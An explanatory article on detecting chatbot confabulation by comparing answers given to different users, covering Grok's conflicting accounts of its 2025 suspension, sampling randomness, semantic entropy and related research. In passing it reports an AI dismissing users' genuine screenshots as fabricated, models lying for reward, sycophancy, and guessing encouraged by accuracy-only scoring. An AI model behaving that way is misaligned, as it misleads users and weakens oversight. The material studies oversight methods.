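# Comparing chatbot answers across users to detect confabulation

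## What confabulation is and why separate conversations can expose it

Comparing chatbot answers across users is a way to find where a chatbot makes things up. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Grok runs on a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Millions of people use the same model, each in a separate conversation, or instance, that normally has no access to other users' questions and answers. Sometimes two people ask the same chatbot the same question and get answers that cannot both be true. Anyone who compares the two answers can tell that at least one is false, even without knowing the truth. The method targets confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail could have changed them. It is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to check AI systems whose outputs are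 too numerous or too difficult for people to verify.

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the platform X, gave users conflicting explanations after X briefly suspended its account on 11 August 2025. Users put the outage at under half an hour, according to Gizmodo (2025). After the account returned, they asked Grok what had happened. One reply attributed the suspension to "inappropriate posts", which xAI had since removed. Grok told other users that it had been suspended for stating that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza, and told others that no suspension had taken place. Al-Sibai's *Grok Offers Bizarre Explanations for Why It Was Deactivated* lists further replies, including some that cited a glitch or incidents in July and several that dismissed users' screenshots of the suspended account as fabricated. X gave no official explanation, according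 to Dawn's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025). Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and added that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended".

"Briefly suspended" and "never suspended" cannot both be true, which anyone can see without inside knowledge of X. The other answers are harder to check against one another. A post about Gaza could have been the inappropriate post, in which case both of those explanations are true. The Hill's *Grok account briefly suspended on X* (2025) quoted a reply in which the reason "remains unclear", which contradicts none of the proposed causes. That reply also described what Grok had claimed in posts since deleted, so the conversations were not entirely separate. Users also did not all ask the same thing in the same way. Some attached a screenshot, and others wrote in another language. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking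 site, found a French reply that attributed the suspension to a post on homicide rates by race and a Portuguese one that suggested bugs or mass reporting. Some of this variation is probably due to chance and some to the users' own messages. Musk had a motive for playing the episode down, but the variation is what one would expect if he was right and the model had no information about the cause.

### How one model gives two answers

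A language model does not look an answer up. It builds the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, often three or four characters long. At each step the model computes a probability for every token it could add, given the question and everything it has produced so far. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats the process. The draw depends on a random seed, a number that sets the random-number generator going and has nothing to do with the question. The probability of a whole answer s to a question x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

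P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | s₁, x) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) × …

The tokens a chatbot samples early in an answer constrain the ones that follow. If someone asks for a birthday and the first token happens to be "15", the rest of the answer will complete a date on the fifteenth of some month, in the same confident tone as for any other date.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so all instances should in theory produce the same text, but in practice they do not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that an open model given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. Computers round off when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of the additions can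 change the result, and that order depends on how many requests the server is handling together. Other people's requests can therefore change which of two almost equally likely tokens the software picks. When the company's engineers substituted routines that always add in the same order, all 1,000 texts matched.

Their 80 texts also show that different wording doesn't always mean disagreement. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Queens is in New York City, so a comparison by exact wording would have recorded a disagreement where there was none.

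How often two users get the same answer depends on how the model spreads its probability over answers with different meanings. If it puts 98% on one date, two separate conversations will both give that date about 96% of the time. If it spreads its probability evenly over the days of the year, the two dates will match about once in 365 times.

### Confabulation and its neighbours

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, define confabulations as fluent claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it is sensitive to irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes named the correct variant of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a different one, G12D. Hallucination is the broader term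 for any false or unsupported statement by a language model. OATML, the Oxford research group behind the paper, explains in a blog post of the same title that it wanted a narrower term because "hallucination" had grown to cover almost every way of being wrong, and there is no reason to expect a single mechanism behind them all.

Two contradictory answers to the same question meet both parts of the definition. At least one must be wrong, and since nothing relevant differed between the two conversations, the user who got the wrong answer could as easily have got the other one. The contradiction does not show which answer is wrong, or whether either is right. When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered only 2 or 3. The correct number is 1, so a majority vote would have chosen a wrong answer.

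Agreement is weaker evidence than contradiction, though it becomes stronger with more users. Suppose a model gives each of the two sotorasib answers half the time. Two users will then agree in half of all cases and notice nothing, while ten users will all agree only once in 512. But if the split is nine to one, ten users will all agree about 35% of the time.

Several other kinds of error look the same as confabulation to the person who receives them. A consistent error is wrong but not arbitrary, because the model gives the same answer nearly every time. Farquhar and colleagues trace such errors to mistakes in the training text, such as common misconceptions, and they also distinguish systematic failures of reasoning from confabulation. Grok seems to have made a consistent error in the same month as its suspension, when it repeatedly identified a news photograph of a malnourished girl in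 Gaza, taken on 2 August 2025, as an old picture from Yemen, as Gizmodo reported. Users who compared its answers about that photograph would mostly have seen the same wrong answer and been reassured by the agreement.

Outdated information behaves in much the same way. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that training text stops at a fixed date. If an office has changed hands since then, a model may name the previous holder to every user who asks. If some instances search the web and others do not, their answers will conflict because of the search, even though none has confabulated.

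Misreading a supplied source is another kind of error. If a user uploads a contract and the chatbot misstates a clause, comparing answers across users won't reveal the mistake, because nobody else has asked about that contract. The user can still check the answer against the contract itself.

Confabulation also differs from lying, a term Farquhar and colleagues use for cases in which a model produces a falsehood in pursuit of a reward. The content of such a falsehood depends on what earns the reward, so it need not change with the random seed, and a model that misleads one user about a subject may mislead all of them in the same way. Training with rewards can also produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A sycophantic model would give contradictory answers to two people with opposite opinions, but would repeat the same answer to each if asked again.

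### Why models guess

Farquhar and colleagues attribute confabulation to a lack of knowledge, but this doesn't explain why a model doesn't output "I don't know" instead. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) begin *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it was known. Its three answers were "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn.

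Their explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training. The first stage, pretraining, fits the model to a large body of text. Errors from this stage concern what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. A model can learn the rules of spelling from examples, but there are no such rules for birthdays. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares predicting arbitrary facts to predicting a pet's birthday from its photograph. A model can get such a fact right only if the training text contained it.

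How often will the text have failed to contain it? Kalai and colleagues use an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of items in a sample that appear exactly once is an estimate of the chance that the next item will be one the sample has missed altogether. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, then roughly a fifth of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthday the text never gave. The model has learned to write like its sources, which usually state a date when they discuss a birthday, so it states one too. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability

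error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. With a billion examples, the two middle terms subtract only about one percentage point from the 20%. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved an earlier version, without questions or "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The bound holds even if the training text contains no errors. It is also consistent with the fact that models seldom err on facts that the text repeats many times, such as Einstein's birthday or the capitals of countries.

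The theorem sets a minimum on how often a model is wrong, but it doesn't establish whether the wrong answers vary. Calibration links the two. A calibrated model has to spread its probability over many dates when guessing a stranger's birthday, because answering "1 January" for everyone would attach near-certainty to a claim that is true about once in 365 times. But calibration is a property of pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues reproduce measurements of GPT-4 in which later training damaged it, so a finished chatbot's guesses may not stay spread out. Some guesses also have an obvious favourite. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* gives the example of filling in the surname of "my friend Mr. …", where the best guess is "Smith" because it is the most common surname. A model that always gave its best guess would invent the same Smith for every user, and comparing their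 answers would not expose the confabulation.

The later stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant and could in principle teach it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Of ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave a little. OpenAI's summary includes an example in which scoring by accuracy alone favors the model that makes far more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right 24% of the time and wrong 75%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 22% of the time and wrong only 26%, because it declined to answer about half the questions.

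Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in advance that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p exceeds t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident.

Models differ widely in how readily they abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models invented species names and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA", and the share of made-up classifications ranged from 0.5% to 92% across models. Comparing answers across users can reveal the most confabulation in models at the upper end of that range, because "I don't know" does not contradict a specific answer such as a date.

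There is direct evidence that comparing a model's repeated answers can expose guesses. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the published successor to the 2025 paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every question twice independently, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. The system kept the first answer if they were and abstained otherwise. The error rates below follow from the scores the paper gives with and without a penalty for mistakes.

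| Model | Correct, no comparison | Correct, with comparison | Wrong, no comparison | Wrong, with comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

Comparing each answer with one extra answer removed about two thirds of the errors of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. It removed only a third of those of Claude Opus 4.5, which had already declined about a third of the questions and may have had fewer guesses left to catch. The comparison also discarded some correct answers, up to 13 points for Grok 4. On 9% to 20% of the questions, a wrong answer survived because the second answer seemed to agree with it. These figures come from replay, in which researchers put an identical question to fresh instances. They do not apply directly to real users, who word their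 questions differently and ask them in different conversations.

### The argument in six premises

The argument that disagreement between a chatbot's answers to different users can detect confabulation depends on six premises. Premises 1 to 4 concern what disagreement reveals, and premises 5 and 6 concern whether anyone can gather the answers.

1. **Made-up answers vary between conversations and known ones do not.** Kalai's three birthdays and the two-answer test both support this as a tendency. The invented Mr. Smith is an exception to the first half, and the correct answers that the test threw away are exceptions to the second.

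2. **Contradiction can be told from harmless difference, and chance from the effect of context.** "Queens" and "New York City" must count as agreement. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely a set of answers is spread over different meanings, addresses that half of the premise. It does not settle whether a French-speaking user got another story about Grok by chance or because of the French.

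3. **The errors that matter show as disagreement.** The misdated photograph from Gaza did real damage, and Grok made that mistake repeatedly.

4. **The signal still works where nobody can check the answer.** Such questions are where the method would be worth most. SimpleQA has an answer key, and success on questions with a key may not extend to questions without one.

5. **Enough comparable answers reach one place.** Grok's replies about its suspension were public posts, and many people asked about the same event within hours. Most chatbot conversations are private, and their users may never learn that anyone else asked the same thing.

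6. **Answers can be pooled without exposing users.** Pooling means bringing answers given to different people together for comparison, and an answer is of little use without its question. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, their employers and their marriages, often in enough detail to identify them.

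## How contradiction among answers is measured

The second premise of the argument requires a way to tell a contradiction from a harmless difference. Two answers contradict each other only if they cannot both be true, for example if one dates a novel to 1934 and the other to 1936. Harmless differences can be in wording, as between "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", or in selection, as when two people ask for a good detective novel and get different titles, which may both be good.

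Whether two answers that list different items contradict each other depends on the question. If two users ask for some countries that border France, one may get Spain and Italy and the other Belgium and Germany, and both answers are correct. If they ask for all the countries that border France, leaving one out implies that it doesn't border France, so two different lists contradict each other.

### Recommendation lists that almost never repeat

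Product recommendations vary a great deal without contradicting one another. Rand Fishkin of the marketing research company SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, which sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers, recruited 600 volunteers to put 12 fixed prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search. Topics included chef's knives, headphones, cancer hospitals and science fiction novels. The volunteers completed 2,961 runs, with 60 to 100 for each prompt on each platform, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* reports that the same prompt produced the same list of names less than once in 100 times, and the same list in the same order about once in 1,000. Lists ranged from two or three names to ten or more.

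Lists rarely repeat even if a model has stable preferences, so the differences between them don't show that the chatbots were making up their recommendations. Suppose ten brands each have a 75% chance of appearing in an answer, independently of one another. Two answers agree about a particular brand, by both including it or both omitting it, with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. They agree about all ten with probability 0.625¹⁰, which is about 0.9%. The volunteers' answers did show such preferences. Search Engine Land reports that in some categories certain names appeared in 60% to 90% of answers. Answers were more alike for small markets, such as regional service providers, than for novels, where there are far more options.

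Comparing whole lists of recommendations would raise a false alarm almost every time, and it would also miss real confabulations. If a chatbot recommends a cancer hospital that does not exist, another user's list that omits the hospital does not contradict the recommendation. An invented name would probably appear in few answers, but so would the name of a little-known real hospital. Asking a specific question about each hospital, such as when it opened, would be more useful because two answers can contradict each other.

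### Verdicts that overlap

Fact-checking labels pose a different problem because two labels can both fit the same claim. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jordanov (2026) gave five leading AI models 1,000 claims that users had submitted to the fact-checking platform Lenz. Each model had to label every claim True, Mostly True, Misleading or False, without explanation. At least two models gave different labels on 67% of the claims. Jordanov reasoned that only one label can be correct, so at least one model must be wrong whenever they disagree.

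That reasoning fails because many claims are both true and misleading. In kostaj's thread *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*, a commenter picked out the claim that all almonds come from California. Four of the models labelled it False and Claude Opus 4.7 labelled it Misleading. "False" is right, because other countries grow almonds too. But California grows most of the world's almonds, so "Misleading" is also defensible.

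The second version of the study, Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks* from July 2026, replaced "Misleading" with "Mixed" and "Mostly False" and gave the models a short definition of each label. Five newer models, all with web search, labelled a new set of claims. They still disagreed on 63% of the 997 claims for which all five returned a usable label. On 40% of the claims, their labels differed by only one step on the scale, such as True and Mostly True. Labels differed by two or more steps on 23% of the claims, including the 3% that one model labelled True and another labelled False.

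The 23% is a better estimate of how often the models disagreed about the facts, although Lenz cautions that even a two-step gap can come from different readings of "Mixed". People also disagree over such labels. The annotators of AVeriTeC, a large fact-checking dataset, reached an agreement score of 0.619, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Both versions compare different models, so their percentages don't measure how often two users of the same chatbot get different verdicts. The same problem with labels arises when comparing answers from one chatbot, though. If it calls a claim "true" in one conversation and "mostly true" in another, the difference doesn't show that it made something up.

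### Semantic entropy step by step

Farquhar and colleagues compute semantic entropy, the spread of a set of answers over different meanings, in three steps:

1. Put the same question to the model several times, changing only the random seed. Their main experiments used ten answers.
2. Sort the answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that neither can be true without the other being true.
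3. Take the share p of answers in each group and compute H = −Σ p log₂ p, where Σ means adding up over all the groups.

The second step, sorting the answers by meaning, is the difficult one. A language model does it and has to take the question into account. "Paris" on its own entails nothing, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "Paris is the capital of France." Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two answers and asked whether the first entailed the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each new answer joins the first group it matches or starts a new one. The algorithm compares it with only one member of each group, since all the members should mean the same thing. Ten answers with ten different meanings require 45 comparisons, each in both directions.

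The original formula weights each answer by the probability the model assigned it. Chatbot users normally do not see those probabilities, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested a discrete version, which counts every answer once, and found that it worked about as well. The discrete version suits cross-user comparison because it requires only the text of the answers. Farquhar and colleagues estimate that computing semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as answering the question once. Pooling answers that users have already received avoids the computation needed to generate them, but the answers still have to be sorted.

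Suppose ten users ask when a certain bridge opened. Four get the answer 1931, three get 1934, two get 1928 and one gets 1952.

| Year given | Answers | p | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.529 |
| 1934 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.521 |
| 1928 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.464 |
| 1952 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.332 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.846 |

The semantic entropy is about 1.85 bits. It would be 0 if all ten users got the same answer and 2 if the four years were equally common, so these answers are spread almost as widely as four groups can be.

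The same shares also give a measure that is easier to picture, the chance that two random users get different years. They get the same year with probability 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30, so their answers differ 70% of the time. Neither measure depends on which year is right or how far apart the years are, so 1931 and 1934 count as no closer than 1931 and 1952.

### Where the grouping goes wrong

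Semantic entropy counts two answers as different if they are not equivalent, even if they don't contradict each other. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of its answers gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and another gave only the year. The full date entails the year, but not the reverse, so the algorithm put the answers in separate groups. It predicted a confabulation, although the answers were compatible and the year was right.

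For longer texts they used a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. That rule would have grouped the BSkyB answers together, but it can hide a real contradiction. Suppose three users get "1998", "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998". The year alone matches both full dates, which contradict each other. If the algorithm starts a group with the year and compares later answers only with that, it puts all three in one group and doesn't detect the contradiction.

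The sorting model can also miss a difference that matters. The model under test gave both "brain" and "central nervous system" when asked what encephalitis is an inflammation of, and the sorting step treated them as the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues point out that they are different answers to this question. They recommend checking real examples before relying on the method, though they generally found that comparing two answers is much easier for a language model than answering the original question.

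### How many users it takes to reveal a split

A group of users can notice a contradiction only if at least two of them get different answers. If n users each get an independent answer, the chance that all of them get the answer with share p is pⁿ. The chance that they do not all agree is therefore

1 − Σ pⁿ

For the bridge, this is 70% with two users, 90% with three and 99% with five. It rises much more slowly if one answer dominates:

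| Users | Split of 40/30/20/10% | Split of 90/10% | Split of 99/1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 18% | 2% |
| 5 | 99% | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | over 99% | 65% | 10% |
| 30 | over 99% | 96% | 26% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 63% |
| 300 | over 99% | over 99% | 95% |

In larger groups, the chance of seeing a disagreement depends mostly on the share of the most common answer. If that share is 90%, a group needs 29 users for a 95% chance of seeing a disagreement, and if it is 99%, the group needs 299. Two users comparing answers can therefore catch a chatbot that is guessing wildly, but they will usually miss an occasional error.

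Larger groups of users also produce more false alarms. Suppose every user's answer means the same thing, but the sorting model wrongly separates an answer from the first one 2% of the time. With ten users there are nine such comparisons, and the chance of at least one false split is about 17%. With 100 users it is 86%. For a popular question, a second group of answers is therefore weak evidence of contradiction, and it is better to count the answers outside the largest group.

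### Why small samples understate the spread

Measuring semantic entropy accurately takes more answers than detecting that answers disagree. If a model asked for a stranger's birthday is equally likely to give any of 365 dates, its true entropy is log₂ 365, or 8.5 bits. Ten answers can form at most ten groups, so an estimate based on them cannot exceed log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. The estimate assigns zero probability to every date that did not come up and too much to those that did.

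McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured this shortfall in five open models with up to 12 billion parameters. They used the entropy of 100 answers, weighted by the models' probabilities, as a stand-in for the true value. The discrete version with ten answers was too low on average.

Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the few animals they have caught, and McCabe and colleagues borrow their solution. It begins with the estimator behind the birthday theorem in the previous section, which uses the share of answers that appear exactly once. In the bridge example only 1952 appears once, so the estimated chance that an eleventh user would get a fifth year is 10%. The remaining 90% is the coverage, C. The corrected entropy is

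H = −Σ Cp log₂(Cp) / (1 − (1 − Cp)ⁿ)

Multiplying by C leaves some probability for years that none of the sampled answers gave. The denominator is the chance that a group of that size would appear in a sample of n answers. Dividing by it gives more weight to rare groups, which a small sample often misses. For the bridge, the correction raises the entropy from 1.85 to 2.10 bits.

This correction fails if every answer is different, because coverage is then zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Ten random guesses at a birthday would all differ about 88% of the time, so the formula is likely to fail when a model is guessing freely among many answers. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) avoids this by solving for m, the total probability of the unseen answers. It scales down the observed shares to make room for m and spreads m over an estimated number of unseen answers. It then calculates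 how much probability a sample of that size would miss on average if those shares were correct, and chooses the m that equals the result. In simulations with ten draws from each of 72 distributions, this method had the lowest average error of those compared whenever there were more possible answers than draws.

The number of different meanings the answers can have also varies by question, and nobody knows it in advance. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) learns from a small set of training questions how many meanings answers tend to have. It then rules out any number smaller than the count already seen and averages the entropy over the remaining numbers.

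Finding errors does not necessarily require a more accurate entropy estimate. On biomedical questions, the best correction in McCabe and colleagues reduced the mean squared error of the entropy estimate by more than half for all five models. But two estimates of the number of distinct meanings flagged wrong answers better than the entropy measures did. Counting the different stories users have received may therefore be enough for a first check. McCabe and colleagues also stress that all these methods measure diversity of meaning, not error. To study the difference, they assembled a set of questions with many acceptable answers, including one with 722. A model could vary its answers to such a question and be right every time.

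### How well semantic entropy finds errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They used 400 test questions from each of five sets: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and arithmetic word problems. Some sets come with passages that contain the answers, but the researchers withheld these because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. GPT-4 judged whether each model's best answer matched the reference answer.

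The main score for the detectors was AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, scored 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which treats each wording as a separate answer, scored 0.691. Asking the model whether its own answer was true, after showing it a list of alternatives it had produced, scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's internal state for questions with known answers scored 0.687, and it did worse on kinds of question it had not seen in training.

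With a score of 0.790, the method still ranks a wrong answer below a right one about a fifth of the time. Some of those failures are consistent errors, which repeated sampling cannot detect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard the score as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations in particular.

The models in this test date from 2023, and those in McCabe and colleagues' tests were small. The closest evidence for leading models of late 2025 is the two-answer test by Kalai and colleagues, which removed many errors but did not compute an entropy. It suggests that comparing answers is still useful with better models, but it does not show whether the more elaborate measures would do better than a simple check for agreement.

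### Long answers

Most chatbot answers contain many claims, which brings back the problem of selection. If a model writes two biographies of the same person, one may describe the person's family and the other their career, so every sentence will differ even if the model knows all the facts. Farquhar and colleagues solve this by turning each claim into questions with specific answers.

Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but are not widely covered elsewhere online. GPT-4 then split the biographies into 150 claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim would answer, without giving the answer away, and answered each question three times. The researchers computed the semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim and averaged it over the six questions. If more than half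 of the answers to a question were refusals such as "unknown", they treated the uncertainty as maximal. A search for contradictions between users would have to leave refusals out instead.

The method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The main source of error was questions that missed the point of the claim. A comparison across users would face the same difficulty, since somebody has to decide which question each sentence in a long answer addresses.

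*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) leaves the sentences as they are and compares each one with other complete answers. GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, and human annotators found that 73% of the 1,908 sentences contained at least some false information. The system then sampled 20 more passages on each topic and measured how far they conflicted with each sentence of the first. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of measuring conflict: comparing similarity of meaning, comparing word frequencies, setting a multiple-choice quiz on the passages, using a model trained to recognise contradiction, and asking a general language model. They report that comparing passages detected false sentences considerably better than methods based on GPT-3's token probabilities.

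Two of the five variants can score an omission as a contradiction. In one, a general language model judges whether another passage supports the sentence, and "no" counts as full inconsistency, even if the passage does not mention the subject. The other uses a trained model to estimate the chances that a passage entails the sentence, contradicts it or is neutral. It then ignores the neutral part and divides the chance of contradiction by the combined chance of contradiction and entailment. If a passage is 90% likely to be neutral, 8% likely to contradict the sentence and 2% likely to entail it, the contradiction score is 80%. With 20 passages on the same topic, a true detail that the model being checked seldom mentions could look like an invention.

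### When users phrase the question differently

Real users rarely type the same words. In another part of the SparkToro study, 142 participants each wrote their own prompt asking for headphones for a relative who travels. The prompts had an average semantic similarity of only 0.081. Even so, Search Engine Journal reports that Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55% to 77% of the 994 answers. Prompts for gaming or podcasting headphones brought up different brands. Users who want the same thing can therefore get comparable answers even when they word their requests very differently.

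Rephrasing a question can reveal errors that repeating it would miss. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that said no each time it was asked whether 3691 is a prime number, but correctly said yes when asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one. The error still counts as arbitrary, because an equivalent phrasing should matter as little to the answer as the random seed does. The chatbot also gave inconsistent reasons, saying once that 3691 is divisible by 7 and 13 and another time that it is divisible by 7 and 19. Comparing only the yes-or-no answers would miss this difference.

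SAC3 builds on this by asking a language model for several equivalent versions of a question and discarding any that change its meaning. It then compares questions and answers together, because the same word can mean opposite things after different questions. For example, "yes" to "Is 3691 prime?" agrees with "no" to "Does 3691 have any factors besides 1 and itself?". The system can also ask a second model the same questions. Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.994 on questions about prime numbers and 0.970 on questions about US senators. On two sets of open-ended questions, they report scores of 0.880 and 0.772, which are 0.138 and 0.067 higher than the scores from repeating a single phrasing.

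The open-ended results are more informative than those from the prime-number test, because every number in that test was prime, so the right answer was always yes, and the wrong answers were a stock denial that Zhang and colleagues had supplied. The method can also draw on a second model, so the headline scores do not show how much of the gain comes from rephrasing alone. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a later survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), concludes that consistency methods depend heavily on how varied the prompts are and struggle with subtle factual errors.

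A model that answers a question consistently may still change its answer when the conversation contains misleading material, which rephrasing the question does not test. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that the open model Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading material, such as messages from other AI agents that favoured a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

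To predict which answers would hold up, Xu and colleagues asked about related facts. For a question about who held a certain office, for example, they also asked about that person's career. Their score multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the corresponding shares for about eight related questions. In one set of tests with four models, accuracy fell by 11 to 19 percentage points for the highest-scoring answers and by 23 to 29 points for the lowest-scoring. Calculating the score requires knowing the correct answers, so it cannot be used to find confabulations about facts nobody has checked. Because accuracy fell even for the highest-scoring answers, thirty identical answers in fresh conversations do not guarantee the same answer in a conversation where someone has already pasted in a misleading article.

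## Why two users get different answers

Two users may get contradictory answers because the random draw came out differently, or because their conversations differed in some way that affected the answer, such as the language, the date or what the user seemed to believe. Disagreement is a sign of guessing only if these two explanations can be told apart, which is the second half of premise 2.

### Random draws and rounding

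The simplest way to measure the effect of chance is to ask the same question in several new chats. Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic lies*, did this in October 2023 with 28 questions about Russian disinformation on the war in Ukraine. Four people each put every question to Perplexity, Google Bard and Bing Chat, using a new chat each time and working from the same university network at about the same time. Coders then marked whether each of the 336 answers matched an expert baseline fully, partly or not at all. Two instances of the same chatbot got different marks on 3% to 53% of the questions, depending on the pair; the lowest figure was for Perplexity and the highest for Bing Chat. When asked whether Ukraine had committed genocide in Donbas, one instance of Bard answered no and another called it a realistic possibility.

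Chance probably explains much of this variation, but perhaps not all. The three chatbots searched the web, so different instances may have used different pages, and Makhortykh and colleagues could not rule out personalisation. Also, a full match and a partial match do not necessarily contradict each other.

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of chance. They asked ChatGPT ten times, with the same prompt, whether each of 719 hypotheses from business research papers was true. The mid-2025 version, GPT-5 mini, matched the papers' findings all ten times for 72.9% of the hypotheses and contradicted them all ten times for 13.9%. Its answers varied on the remaining 13.2%, down from 19.8% for GPT-3.5 a year earlier. In several cases the answers split evenly, five true and five false, as Cicek explained in Washington State University's *AI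 gets a D*.

These figures support treating random variation as a sign of guessing. About 20% of all answers were wrong. The hypotheses that ChatGPT got wrong every time account for 13.9 percentage points of that, which leaves about 6 points for the 13.2% of hypotheses on which its answers varied. Nearly half of the answers to those hypotheses were therefore wrong, about as many as random guessing would produce. But roughly 70% of the wrong answers came from hypotheses on which ChatGPT never varied, and repeating the question would not have exposed those errors.

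Rounding differences on the company's servers add to the variation. They depend on how busy a server is, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that they also depend on the number and type of processors. The effect is largest in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, because a tiny difference in an early step can lead to a different line of reasoning. *MEME* (2026), a test of memory systems, lists routing as another source of variation in models that send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks.

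Rounding differences don't depend on who is asking, so they can be grouped with the random draw. A contradiction that begins with a near-tie between two tokens still indicates some uncertainty, though the model may have been uncertain only about wording. Companies could remove the effect by using routines that always add numbers in the same order, but this would slow their servers. In a test by Thinking Machines, a server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with standard software and 42 seconds with an improved version of these routines.

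### Updates, experiments and search results

Two users of the same chatbot may not be using the same model. Companies sometimes replace their models, and some send easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower one. If the old model always gives one date for an event and the new model always gives another, at least one of them is wrong, but neither is necessarily guessing. Outsiders usually can't see which model produced an answer, so they may mistake such a difference for random variation.

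Two users may also get different answers because the company is running an A/B test. It gives randomly chosen users a different version of its product and compares the results, as Instacart did with grocery prices. One group might always get one answer and the other group another. If someone collected only one answer from each user, the results would look the same as if the model's answers varied randomly each time.

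For ordinary queries, when a user asks seems to matter little, even though search results change by the minute. In *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026) put 100 queries to ChatGPT three times on each of 12 occasions over six days in July 2026. They measured overlap as the number of websites that two answers both cited, divided by the number that at least one of them cited. Overlap was 0.304 for repeats on the same occasion and 0.279 for answers from different days, so asking again immediately changed the sources almost as much as asking on another day.

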